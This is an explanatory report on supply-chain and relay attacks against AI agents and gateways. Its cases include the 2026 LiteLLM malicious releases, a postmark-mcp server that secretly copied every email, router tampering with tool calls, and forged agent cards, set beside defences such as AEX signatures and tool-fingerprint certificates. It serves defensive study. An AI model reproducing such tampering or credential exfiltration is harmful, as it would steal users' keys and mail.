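Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a protocol that leaves ordinary routers in place and adds a signature to each answer. The signer, or issuer, could be the model provider or a gateway that the user trusts. In simplified form, the signature is

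attestation = signature(hash of request, hash of answer, nonce).

The user's software calculates both hashes from the request it sent and the answer it received. If a router has changed the delivery address in a tool call, the second hash won't match, and the software can refuse to place the order.

Honest relays change requests too. A company's gateway might add a standard instruction, and a router might fill in default settings. The user can allow for this by leaving certain fields out of the hash. Alternatively, each relay can sign a receipt that gives the hash of the request before and after its change. For the shirt order, the receipts might record

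h₀ (user's order) → h₁ (gateway adds "reply in English") → h₂ (router adds default settings).

Each arrow stands for one receipt. The issuer signs h₀, h₂ and the hash of the answer, and includes the receipts. The user's software checks that the first receipt starts at h₀, that the second starts where the first ended, and that the last ends at h₂. If a router deleted the $30 limit and signed no receipt, the provider would receive a request with a different hash, and the chain would have a gap. Similar receipts cover changes to the answer on its way back.

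A receipt identifies the router and the policy it followed, but does not show whether the change was reasonable. A router on the user's trusted list could delete the $30 limit, sign a receipt for the deletion and pass every check. The protection therefore depends on whom the user trusts to make changes.

Models usually send their answers piece by piece, so AEX links the pieces:

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ)),

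where chain₀ comes from the hashes of the request. Anyone who adds, removes or reorders a piece changes the final value, which the issuer signs at the end. The issuer can also sign checkpoints along the way, but only if no relay rewrites the answer. Otherwise the user's software can verify nothing until the last piece arrives. Xie and colleagues object that a check at the end comes too late for an agent that acts on a tool call as soon as it appears. An agent could wait for the full answer before acting, which would make it slower.

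AEX does not prove which model computed the answer. The issuer signs hashes of the text, which are valid whichever model wrote it. A dishonest reseller acting as issuer could therefore sign an answer with a false model name. A signature from OpenAI would be stronger evidence, but only because the user has more reason to believe OpenAI. Guan suggests combining AEX with hardware attestation, which could supply separate evidence of which software ran.

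Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated provider. All 60 automated tests passed, and checking an answer typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

### Who would have to adopt them

To adopt AEGIS, a router's operator must move the relay into an enclave and publish its code. Users must install the sidecar and refuse routers that fail its checks. Model providers do not have to do anything. An operator that steals keys has no reason to adopt AEGIS, so its main use is to help customers recognise an honest operator. Some honest operators may also hesitate, because the enclave does not translate between providers' formats, and a single format for all models is one reason to use a router.

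AEX requires more of model providers. A gateway can sign too, but its signature covers only the answer that reached it. If there is another router between the gateway and the model, the provider has to sign the answer to cover the whole path. Relays that make changes have to sign receipts, and the user's software has to check those receipts against a list of trusted issuers. Even if everyone adopted AEX, a router could still copy a password, because the password passes through the router before the provider signs anything.

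The largest providers don't offer such signatures. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not sign its responses. Anthropic signs the blocks that contain its models' extended reasoning, but not the answer text or the tool calls, which are the parts someone running a malicious router would want to alter. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed tool calls, and in October Crosley still described such signatures as missing.

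A few smaller companies have gone further. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a service that signs every response together with the prompt and the model's name. The signature proves that EigenLabs vouches for all three, but the customer still has to trust EigenLabs about which model produced the response.

Other proposals also need help from the model's side of the router. *VeriRouter* (2026) would let users verify that a router chose the model and rewrote the request according to rules it committed to in advance, but it assumes that providers sign their responses. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) avoids changing the provider's service by placing one program beside the agent and another in front of the model. The two programs sign and encrypt the messages, so the router can read little more than the model's name. Someone the user trusts would have to run the second program.

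*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that no defence will work unless users, routers and providers each gain something from adopting it. The gain for providers is doubtful in the market Liu and colleagues sampled, where many customers use a router because the provider restricts or doesn't sell access in their region. Customers elsewhere can connect directly to the provider without a router.

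## How LiteLLM's own release process published malware in October 2026

A company that doesn't want a router reading its customers' orders can run its own gateway, but it has to trust whoever writes the gateway's software. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that connects to more than 100 model providers. In 2026 attackers twice put malware into copies of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. In March they used a stolen publishing token, and in October they got LiteLLM's own release system to build, sign and publish the malware.

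### Why thieves want a gateway

Suppose the company behind the shopping agent uses LiteLLM to send shirt orders to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gateway keeps the company's key for each provider in one database. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that a thief who breaks into the gateway's server gets every key at once. The thief can then run models at the company's expense. A thief who controls the gateway can also read and alter the shirt orders, as a dishonest router can.

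A gateway can leak keys without a break-in. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a logging fault that could copy credentials in plain text into records that administrators and monitoring systems could read. According to Upwind's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breakdown*, many people also run LiteLLM without choosing it, because other agent software installs it automatically.

### From a leaked key to a signed release

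*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with the company's director of security, Oliver Jensen, traces the October attack to 27 May. That day someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public repository, a shared folder of code on GitHub. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose code changes. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

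The Agent Platform needed access to GitHub for its agents to propose their changes. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation, with no limit on what the token could do. On 10 October the attacker entered the platform with the master key and copied this token. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it doesn't require this of someone using that type of token.

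The attacker could now change any of LiteLLM's repositories. Late that evening, they added workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) to copy the secrets that LiteLLM's build system used, and obtained two engineers' tokens. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026). The security company Socket later found evidence of the runs, as Zanki (2026) reports in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*. The attacker also entered other internal systems, mainly looking for keys to AI models.

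LiteLLM kept its release workflow in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker proposed a change to make the workflow fetch its code from somewhere else, but couldn't get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and made the change directly. By 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the workflow was fetching its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm with one extra hyphen.

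Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only on one physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device rule anyway, and suspects that they used separate tokens to be less conspicuous in the logs.

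Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A few minutes later it appeared as a container image, a ready-to-run package of a program and everything it needs, on Docker Hub and GitHub's own registry. At 12:06 Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. Docker Hub took longest to clear because they had to wake the people who had access to it. Park gives the times for each channel:

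| Channel | Malware available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and the provider keys in the gateway's database, and sent them to litellm.dev, a domain LiteLLM doesn't own. It also installed a backdoor that could download and run more code.

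The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Park cautions that this figure includes automatic copying by mirrors and build systems, so the number of infected computers could be much lower. Within about four and a half hours of the malware's publication, the thieves were using stolen credentials to check which AI models each Amazon cloud account could reach. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

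### How a signed release works

A signed release should let users trace the file they download to the system that built it, and ideally to its source code. Python projects can use Sigstore, trusted publishing and SLSA for this.

Sigstore, which some developers use to sign models, lets a project sign software without storing a long-term key. When a workflow runs on GitHub, GitHub gives it a signed identity statement that names the repository and workflow. Sigstore checks the statement and issues a certificate for a key the workflow has just created, valid for about ten minutes. The workflow signs the release, records the signature in a public transparency log and discards the key. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, can also use an ordinary stored key.

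With trusted publishing, a project tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish its packages. The workflow presents its identity statement from GitHub, and PyPI gives it an upload token that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent token to steal. The workflow can also upload an attestation, which PyPI displays beside the package. The PyPI page for Neul Labs' *High-performance Rust acceleration for LiteLLM*, an unofficial add-on, shows the file's hash and names the publisher as the workflow publish.yml in the repository neul-labs/fast-litellm.

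SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from OpenSSF, grades how well a provenance record resists forgery. It has three levels for builds:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record describes how the project built the package; it need not carry a signature |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach |

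An SLSA record can be much more detailed than a plain signature. In simplified form, it is

record = signature(hash of package, build service, settings, source code and other inputs).

A user can compare each part with what they expect, but even level 3 doesn't require the list of inputs to be complete.

### What the signatures on 1.107.0 covered

By October LiteLLM had adopted much of this. After the March attack it had moved its release workflow to a separate repository, switched to trusted publishing and begun signing its container images with Cosign. It had also locked its version labels on Docker Hub, which prevented anyone from replacing an old release but not from adding a new one.

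LiteLLM confirms that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, so the images carried LiteLLM's signature. In September, LiteLLM's *Verify Docker Image Signature* still told users to check every image against a single stored key, which the company had used since March. Users who followed those instructions on 21 October would presumably have found a valid signature on the malware. The signature covered the finished image and identified the key, but it didn't name the repository that supplied the code.

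The evidence is less complete for the PyPI packages. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, writes that the signature and origin looked correct because the real pipeline had released the packages. With trusted publishing, an attestation would have named the workflow that uploaded the package, which was LiteLLM's genuine release workflow even though its code came from the lookalike repository. But neither Cornelißen nor Wang reproduces an attestation for 1.107.0, so it isn't certain that the packages had one or what it named.

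LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. In mid-November it switched from a stored key to Sigstore's short-lived certificates, so a thief can no longer copy the key and sign images elsewhere. But this change alone wouldn't have exposed the October release as malicious, because the certificate would have named the genuine workflow that the attacker was running.

The attacker in October didn't need a PyPI token, because control of the GitHub accounts was enough to make the trusted workflow publish the malware. This contradicts *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway. The post argues that with trusted publishing, an attacker can't use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package.

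### The stolen publishing token in March

In the earlier attack, on 24 March, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code on GitHub was clean, and the official container image was safe because its components were pinned to specific versions. Upwind noticed that neither PyPI version had a matching release on GitHub.

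Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build. All its steps ran in one shared environment, the environment held permanent publishing credentials, and the build installed Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning it to a specific version. A group called TeamPCP had broken into the Trivy project a few days earlier and released a malicious version. LiteLLM believes this version ran during a security scan and stole the publishing token.

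Researchers disagree about that last step. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply* points to a script that always installed the newest Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked a sample of build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version in every one. The sample could have missed a bad run, so Trivy remains the most likely source, but the exact route is unconfirmed.

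Estimates of how long the packages were available also differ. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but warns that anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, when the deletion was complete, may be affected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a Google investigation that found a window of more than six hours. The figures may differ because the shorter one measures availability on PyPI, while copies stored elsewhere could have lasted longer.

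The difference matters to a company trying to judge its own risk. If its server installed the newest LiteLLM once that day, at a random time, the chance of getting the malware was

40 / 1,440 ≈ 0.03

with the 40-minute window, or 3%. With LiteLLM's longer window of 321 minutes it was 22%. The number of victims is no clearer. The headline figure is 2,500 organisations, but eSecurity Planet notes that research groups' estimates vary considerably.

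### Which checks would have caught each release

A user's software could apply a rule like this before it installs a new version:

accept = (signature is valid) AND (publisher is LiteLLM's release workflow) AND (source is BerriAI/litellm).

In March, LiteLLM was publishing with a permanent token, and PyPI accepts provenance attestations only through trusted publishing. LiteLLM's legitimate releases therefore presumably had no attestations, and their absence from the two March versions would have looked normal. If earlier releases had included them, the two versions would have failed a provenance check immediately, because an attacker with only an upload token couldn't have produced an attestation from the genuine workflow. The useful warning at the time was that the two versions had no matching release on GitHub.

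The October version would probably have passed the first two conditions and failed the third. A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen in the lookalike's name, but a program that compares names exactly would have rejected the lookalike.

The third condition works only if the record lists the code that the workflow fetched. An ordinary PyPI attestation names the publishing workflow's repository, and LiteLLM kept that workflow in a separate repository from its main code. This was a reasonable security measure, but it meant the attestation no longer identified where the source code came from. An SLSA record has a place for the source, but the build service would have had to fill it in.

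The user's installer or PyPI would have to apply the rule. If LiteLLM had written it into its own workflow, the attacker could have used the owner's token to delete it.

A more direct check is to compare the package with the public code, as *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) did for the October release. The source package on PyPI matched a genuine version of LiteLLM's code except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line that put three malicious files into the installable packages. No public version of LiteLLM's code contained that line.

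The comparison would have caught both attacks, but it is hard to automate. A strict version would also have rejected the previous, clean release because of the four harmless edits. The GitHub tag v1.107.0 did not help, because it pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. Someone has to maintain a list of expected differences, which is easier for the project than for each of its users.

| Check | March versions | October version |
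|---|---|---|
| Matching release on GitHub | Failed | Passed, but with different code |
| Provenance record from the right workflow | Would have failed, if users required one | Probably passed |
| Permitted source repository | Would have failed, if users required a record | Would have failed, if the record named the source |
| Package matches public code | Failed | Failed |

### Pinned versions and delayed updates

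Most users don't check provenance, but they can control when they install new software by pinning, which means telling the installer to use one particular version. Cornelißen recommends pinning packages and container images by their hashes, because a label such as "latest" can point to a new file at any time. On 21 October the "latest" label pointed to the malware. A company that had pinned an earlier version by its hash would have avoided both attacks as long as it kept that pin.

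The second habit Cornelißen recommends is to wait a few days before adopting a new version. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* likewise argues for a quarantine period. A delay of one day would have been enough in both cases, even with the longest estimate for March. It matters most to companies that rebuild their software often. If a company installed the newest version 20 times on 21 October, at random times, its chance of getting the malware at least once was

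1 − (1 − 103/1,440)²⁰ ≈ 0.77,

or 77%, compared with 7% for one installation.

Waiting to install a new version works because somebody else examines it first. Machluf reported the October malware within half an hour of its publication. A delay protects much less against malware that stays inactive for weeks, like the router that behaved normally for its first 50 requests.

Old versions also carry risks. After the March attack, LiteLLM suggested pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed a flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a company that pinned 1.82.6 as advised and then forgot to update it would have kept a vulnerable gateway.

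AI makes this trade-off harder. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public security fix as "an immediate blueprint" for attacking anyone who hasn't installed it. The company has therefore opened a private registry, where customers receive the most serious fixes before the public does. The October malware also didn't reach its existing private registry for business customers. Users of the public version get each fix at the same time as attackers, so the same waiting period for every release doesn't suit them. They could wait by default but install urgent security fixes sooner, after comparing them with the public code.

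### Approval by a device, and narrower tokens

LiteLLM's device rule was a good idea, because a remote thief can copy a token but can't press a button in an office. If the rule had been in force, the two engineers' tokens wouldn't have been enough to approve the release. But the attacker also had the owner's token and could have used it to change the rule. Preventing that would require an approval step that a GitHub owner can't override. For example, PyPI could hold each upload until a maintainer confirmed it with a separate physical key. That would slow down urgent fixes, which LiteLLM had relaxed its own rule to speed up.

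Narrower tokens would have stopped the attack sooner and more easily. The Agent Platform only needed to propose code changes. If its token had been limited to that task in a few repositories and barred from editing workflows, the attacker couldn't have stolen the engineers' tokens in the same way or switched off the approval rules. Cancelling the master key in May would have prevented the first step of the attack.

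The company behind the shopping agent could also limit the damage from stolen keys by giving its gateway a separate key for each model provider, with a monthly spending cap, and keeping the key to its payment account on another machine. The October malware would still have stolen the model keys from an infected gateway, and the company would have had to replace them. But the thieves couldn't have run up charges beyond the cap or found the payment key in the gateway's database.

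## Tools that turn harmful after they are approved

Anyone can compare a suspicious LiteLLM release with the project's public code. A user may approve a new tool for an agent based on its name and description, and the tool can then change without losing that approval.

### How an agent learns of a tool

Suppose the user lets the shopping agent send email, so that it can forward receipts and ask the shop about a late parcel. The agent reaches the mail service through an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol. The server may run on the user's own computer or on the tool company's. When the orchestration layer connects to it and asks what it offers, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool expects. An entry might read

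send_email(to, subject, text): "Sends an email from the user's account."

The orchestration layer gives this entry to the model along with the user's instruction. To send a receipt, the model returns a call with the three inputs filled in. The orchestration layer forwards the call to the server, which sends the message and reports success. The model receives the description and the report but never the code that sends the message.

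A careful user can read the server's description, and perhaps its current code, before approving it. A later version can keep the same name and description but do something different. If the server runs on the tool company's computers, the company can change it without the user downloading anything.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) argues that existing security systems miss such changes because they treat a new tool like a new message from the user. An agent can gain or swap tools while its credentials stay valid. Even hardware attestation of the agent's own program doesn't detect this, because the program stays the same when the agent finds a new tool through MCP.

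### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an MCP server called postmark-mcp on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, a public index of JavaScript packages (The Hacker News, 2025). The copy worked normally up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that made the developer's address a hidden recipient of every email.

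The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour, and described the package as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. By Koi's account, the agent called the tool as usual and the tool itself added the recipient, so the addition was not visible to the model. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* instead describes the line as an instruction to agents. If the shopping agent had used this tool, the developer would have received the user's name and address with each receipt. A password-reset email sent through the tool could have let the developer take over an account.

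The developer first uploaded the Postmark-MCP package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). This doesn't support Koi's account, in which people had trusted the tool for months. The download figures also suggest that the package was available only briefly. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, and the email company Paubox gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm, which is less than eight days of downloads at Koi's rate.

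Koi acknowledges that its number of victims is a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, and counted each of these as one organisation, which gives 300. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But one organisation may download a package many times, and some of the downloads were of harmless versions.

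Koi counts 15 clean versions before the harmful one, and a short calculation shows how little comfort that record should have given. If a share *p* of a developer's versions were harmful, at random, the chance of 15 clean ones in a row would be

(1 − *p*)¹⁵.

With *p* at 18%, this is still about 5%. The record therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that nearly one version in five is harmful. It offers even less assurance if the developer is dishonest, because a dishonest developer can wait until people rely on the tool instead of releasing harmful versions at random.

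Koi published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. OSV, a public database of software flaws, added an entry the next day (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). A user who waited one day before each update would have avoided both LiteLLM releases but not this one. A user who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided it.

Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads, but copies already on users' computers kept forwarding mail. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advised anyone who had used the package since mid-September to remove it, replace every password or key they had sent through it, and search their mail logs for the hidden recipient.

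### Certificates that lapse when the tools change

Zhou proposes to tie an agent's credentials to the exact tools it had when someone approved it. A person or organisation issues the agent a certificate that names its model and contains a fingerprint of its tool list. In simplified form, this is

fingerprint = hash(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool).

Whenever the agent asks to use a credential, such as the key to the user's mail account, the checking software calculates the fingerprint again from the tools the agent has now. The rule is

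access = (certificate chain is valid) AND (fingerprints match) AND (credential is within the agent's limits) AND (nobody has revoked the certificate).

A new tool, a new version or one altered line of code changes the fingerprint, and the agent then loses access until a person or organisation approves the new list. A new message from the user doesn't change the fingerprint. An agent can pass some of its authority to another agent, but it can't give the other agent wider limits than its own.

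This would have stopped version 1.0.16 for anyone who had approved an earlier version, as long as the software hashed the installed code itself. The user would then have had to decide whether to approve the update. Koi found that only the one line had changed, so a reviewer who compared the two versions should have seen it, but one who clicked "approve" out of habit would have missed it. By ThaiCERT's dates, a user who followed every release would already have approved many harmless updates within two days. Even at a normal pace, an agent with ten tools that each change once a month would need 120 approvals a year. Someone who first installed the package at version 1.0.16 would have received a valid certificate for the malicious code.

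The protection is weaker for closed-source tools. Outsiders can't hash code they don't have, so Zhou hashes the tool's public description (its name, version and input format) instead. If postmark-mcp had run on its developer's own computer, the developer could have added the hidden recipient without changing the description or the fingerprint. Most shops would presumably offer their search tools as closed-source tools.

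In Zhou's tests, checking a certificate took 97 microseconds. A more private version, which lets an agent prove facts about its tool list without revealing the whole list, took 13.8 milliseconds. In chains of 5 to 20 agents using real models, the whole system added less than 0.02% to the running time. It detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged in these chains and raised no false alarms. Zhou checked nine other attacks only with automated tests of the code. In three more, hostile text steered the agent, and Zhou traced these attacks only after they had happened.

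Hashes make altered tools easy to detect, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The tests don't measure how often people would approve a bad update.

The certificate also names the agent's model, which a fingerprint of the tools can't verify. Without special hardware, Zhou's method is to repeat some of the agent's requests on the named model and compare the answers. If 50 randomly chosen repeats all match, then with 99% confidence a substitute model would give a different answer to at most

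1 − 0.01^(1/50) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9% of requests. The method needs a model that gives nearly the same answer twice, and many don't. Across nine models from seven providers, the average match between repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on a scale where 1 is identical.

### Signing an agent's description

Agents also learn about other agents from descriptions. The shopping agent might deal with the shop's sales agent, which would provide an agent card, a file that lists its identity and skills. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how an attacker could tamper with such a card before any agent reads it. The developer's build system sends the card to storage, and an attacker who gets into the storage can replace it with one that redirects messages or adds harmful tool definitions.

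Red Hat's open-source project Rossoctl, which manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, already had a run-time check. Each running agent receives a cryptographic identity, and Rossoctl verifies it before trusting the agent's card. But the check can still pass if an attacker has altered a genuine agent's card in storage.

The team therefore had the build system sign each card and its provenance record with Sigstore. Before Rossoctl accepts a signed card, it checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected repository and workflow. The two checks cover different risks:

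| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build-time signature | An expected workflow produced this card | Another program presenting a genuine card |
| Run-time identity | The card matches the program now running | A change to the card before the program started |

A company can first run the signature check in an audit mode, which records failures without blocking anything. After the company switches to enforcement, Rossoctl blocks cards with bad signatures but still accepts unsigned cards, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a signed card in storage could therefore substitute an unsigned one, and it would pass the build-time check. Rejecting unsigned cards once every team has started signing would close this gap.

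Red Hat acknowledges that neither check proves an agent has the skills its card lists. The article reports no tests, and the company presents the work as a project under development rather than a supported product.

Red Hat's system covers agent cards, not npm packages, so it would not have examined postmark-mcp. The same build-time method could have exposed the copy from its first version, before it did any harm, because its developer, phanpak, could not have produced a signature from Postmark's own repository. This would have worked only if users required that signature and knew which repository to expect. A user who mistook phanpak's package for the official one might have listed his repository as the trusted source, and every signature would then have been valid. A run-time identity would have shown only that the running program was the one the user had installed.

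### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the theft. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denies it.

Binance's initial report, published on 3 November, traces the attack to June. An engineer on Binance's cryptocurrency wallet team wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.

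In September someone posing as a project director contacted an engineer who was looking for a job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. The malware replaced a genuine development tool on the computer with a version that took commands from the attackers.

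On 20 October the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Funds were still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

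Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, puts much of the blame on AI-assisted programming, which seems too strong. The harmful download in June was a tampered installer that could have fooled an engineer with no interest in AI, and the attackers still needed the fake interview to get back in.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was that the attackers used the victim's own AI tool. The rest was familiar: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. He calls the hack the first large incident on public record in which attackers turned a company's AI tool against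 it.

Segal says only that the attackers used the tool "as part of" reaching the two developers' computers, which leaves open how much the tool contributed. If the attackers could have reached those computers from the infected laptop another way, removing the tool might only have slowed them down.

### A known tool with the wrong person in control

Neither remedy is likely to have stopped the attackers from using Binance's AI tool. The tool belonged to Binance, so a signature showing where it came from would have been genuine and its run-time identity correct. Zhou's certificate would also have stayed valid unless the attackers had changed the tools the AI system could call, and no account of the theft suggests they did. Repeating the tool's requests on the named model would have produced much the same answers, because the model was probably working normally on the attackers' instructions.

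Zhou's system also keeps a signed log of messages between agents and people. In this case, investigators could probably have used the log afterwards to trace the commands to the infected computer or the engineer who owned it.

Checking the software's origin could have helped at two other points in the attack. The tampered Homebrew and the replaced development tool were both altered copies of known software, so comparing their hashes with the publishers' might have exposed them. The coding test was new software from a company that didn't exist, so there was no genuine copy to compare it with.

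Limits on what a tool may do are more useful against a hijacking, because they apply no matter who gives the command. A policy check on each action, like Omega's, could have prevented the AI tool from touching the wallet developers' systems, if someone at Binance had written that rule. The broad deployment permission that Segal mentions is a weakness similar to LiteLLM's unlimited GitHub token. But a limit on the AI tool would not have stopped the last step, in which the attackers used stolen credentials and an ordinary script. To stop that step, the signing service would have needed its own limits, such as requiring a second person to approve very large transfers.

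Segal advises running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. He also thinks an infection like the one in September might go unreported because an employee who reports a suspicious coding test has to admit to looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

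## How Google's Agent Payments Protocol records consent, and where tests broke it

A payment service can check that a credential is valid, but not that the user wanted this shirt at this price. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide signed evidence, called mandates, of what the user agreed to. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also covers purchases that an agent completes after the user has left. Three groups of researchers published security studies of the protocol in 2026. They attacked what the agent reads before anyone signs, so none of them had to break a signature.

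### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | In the shirt order | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The user's agent | Finds the shirt, builds the cart and drafts the mandates |
| Trusted surface | The approval screen | Shows the user the terms and obtains a signature |
| Merchant | The shop | Signs the cart and checks that the agent may buy it |
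| Credential provider | The user's wallet | Checks that the agent may pay and issues a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | The shop's payment company | Checks that the token fits the purchase and takes the payment |

One company may play several roles, which makes the checks by those roles less independent. The approval screen must not use a language model. Every check must also run in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time, so a shop can't leave the decision to its AI sales agent.

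AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the wallet and the payment processor and covers what the agent may pay. Each has a closed form, for one finished order, and an open form, which sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet. Early versions of AP2 had three mandates, intent, cart and payment, and some researchers still use those names. The open mandates roughly replace the old intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate replaces the cart mandate.

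A single hash ties the records together. The shop puts the finished order into a file called the checkout and signs it. In simplified form, the rest follows from that file:

checkout hash = hash(checkout signed by the shop)

closed checkout mandate = signature(checkout hash, signed checkout)

closed payment mandate = signature(checkout hash, payee, amount, card).

A thief who stole the payment mandate for the shirt couldn't use it to buy a television, because the television's checkout has a different hash. The hash also protects the user's privacy, because the wallet learns the amount and the payee but not what is in the cart. Anyone who later holds both mandates can still match them. AP2 requires the shop's signature to contain fresh randomness, so that nobody can guess the contents of a cart and confirm the guess by hashing it.

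### The order with the user present

Suppose the user is holding the phone when the agent finds a blue shirt for $29. The shop signs the checkout with its own key, which commits it to that price. The agent gets the list of available cards from the wallet, picks one, drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the approval screen, which shows the terms. Once the user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, the screen signs both mandates with the user's key.

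The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks the user's signature and issues a payment token limited to this purchase. The agent then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks the signature and compares the checkout hash with the hash of its latest checkout. It must refuse the order if it has changed the price in the meantime. A dishonest shop might skip this step, but its payment processor must also confirm that the token belongs to this checkout, and the payment mandate is for $29.

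Finally, the processor signs a payment receipt and the shop signs a checkout receipt, each with its own key. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. A refusal also produces a receipt, with an error code.

According to AP2's own documentation, when the user approves the finished order, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job as this long sequence, with the shop and the approval screen communicating directly.

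### The order with the user away

The protocol is more useful when the agent makes the purchase later, without the user present. Suppose the shirt costs $35 today, and the user tells the agent to buy it if the price falls to $30 or less. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how this works. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shirts and shops, and the payment mandate sets a maximum of $30 and lists the permitted payees. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The approval screen shows the user these limits and, once the user approves them, signs both mandates with the user's key.

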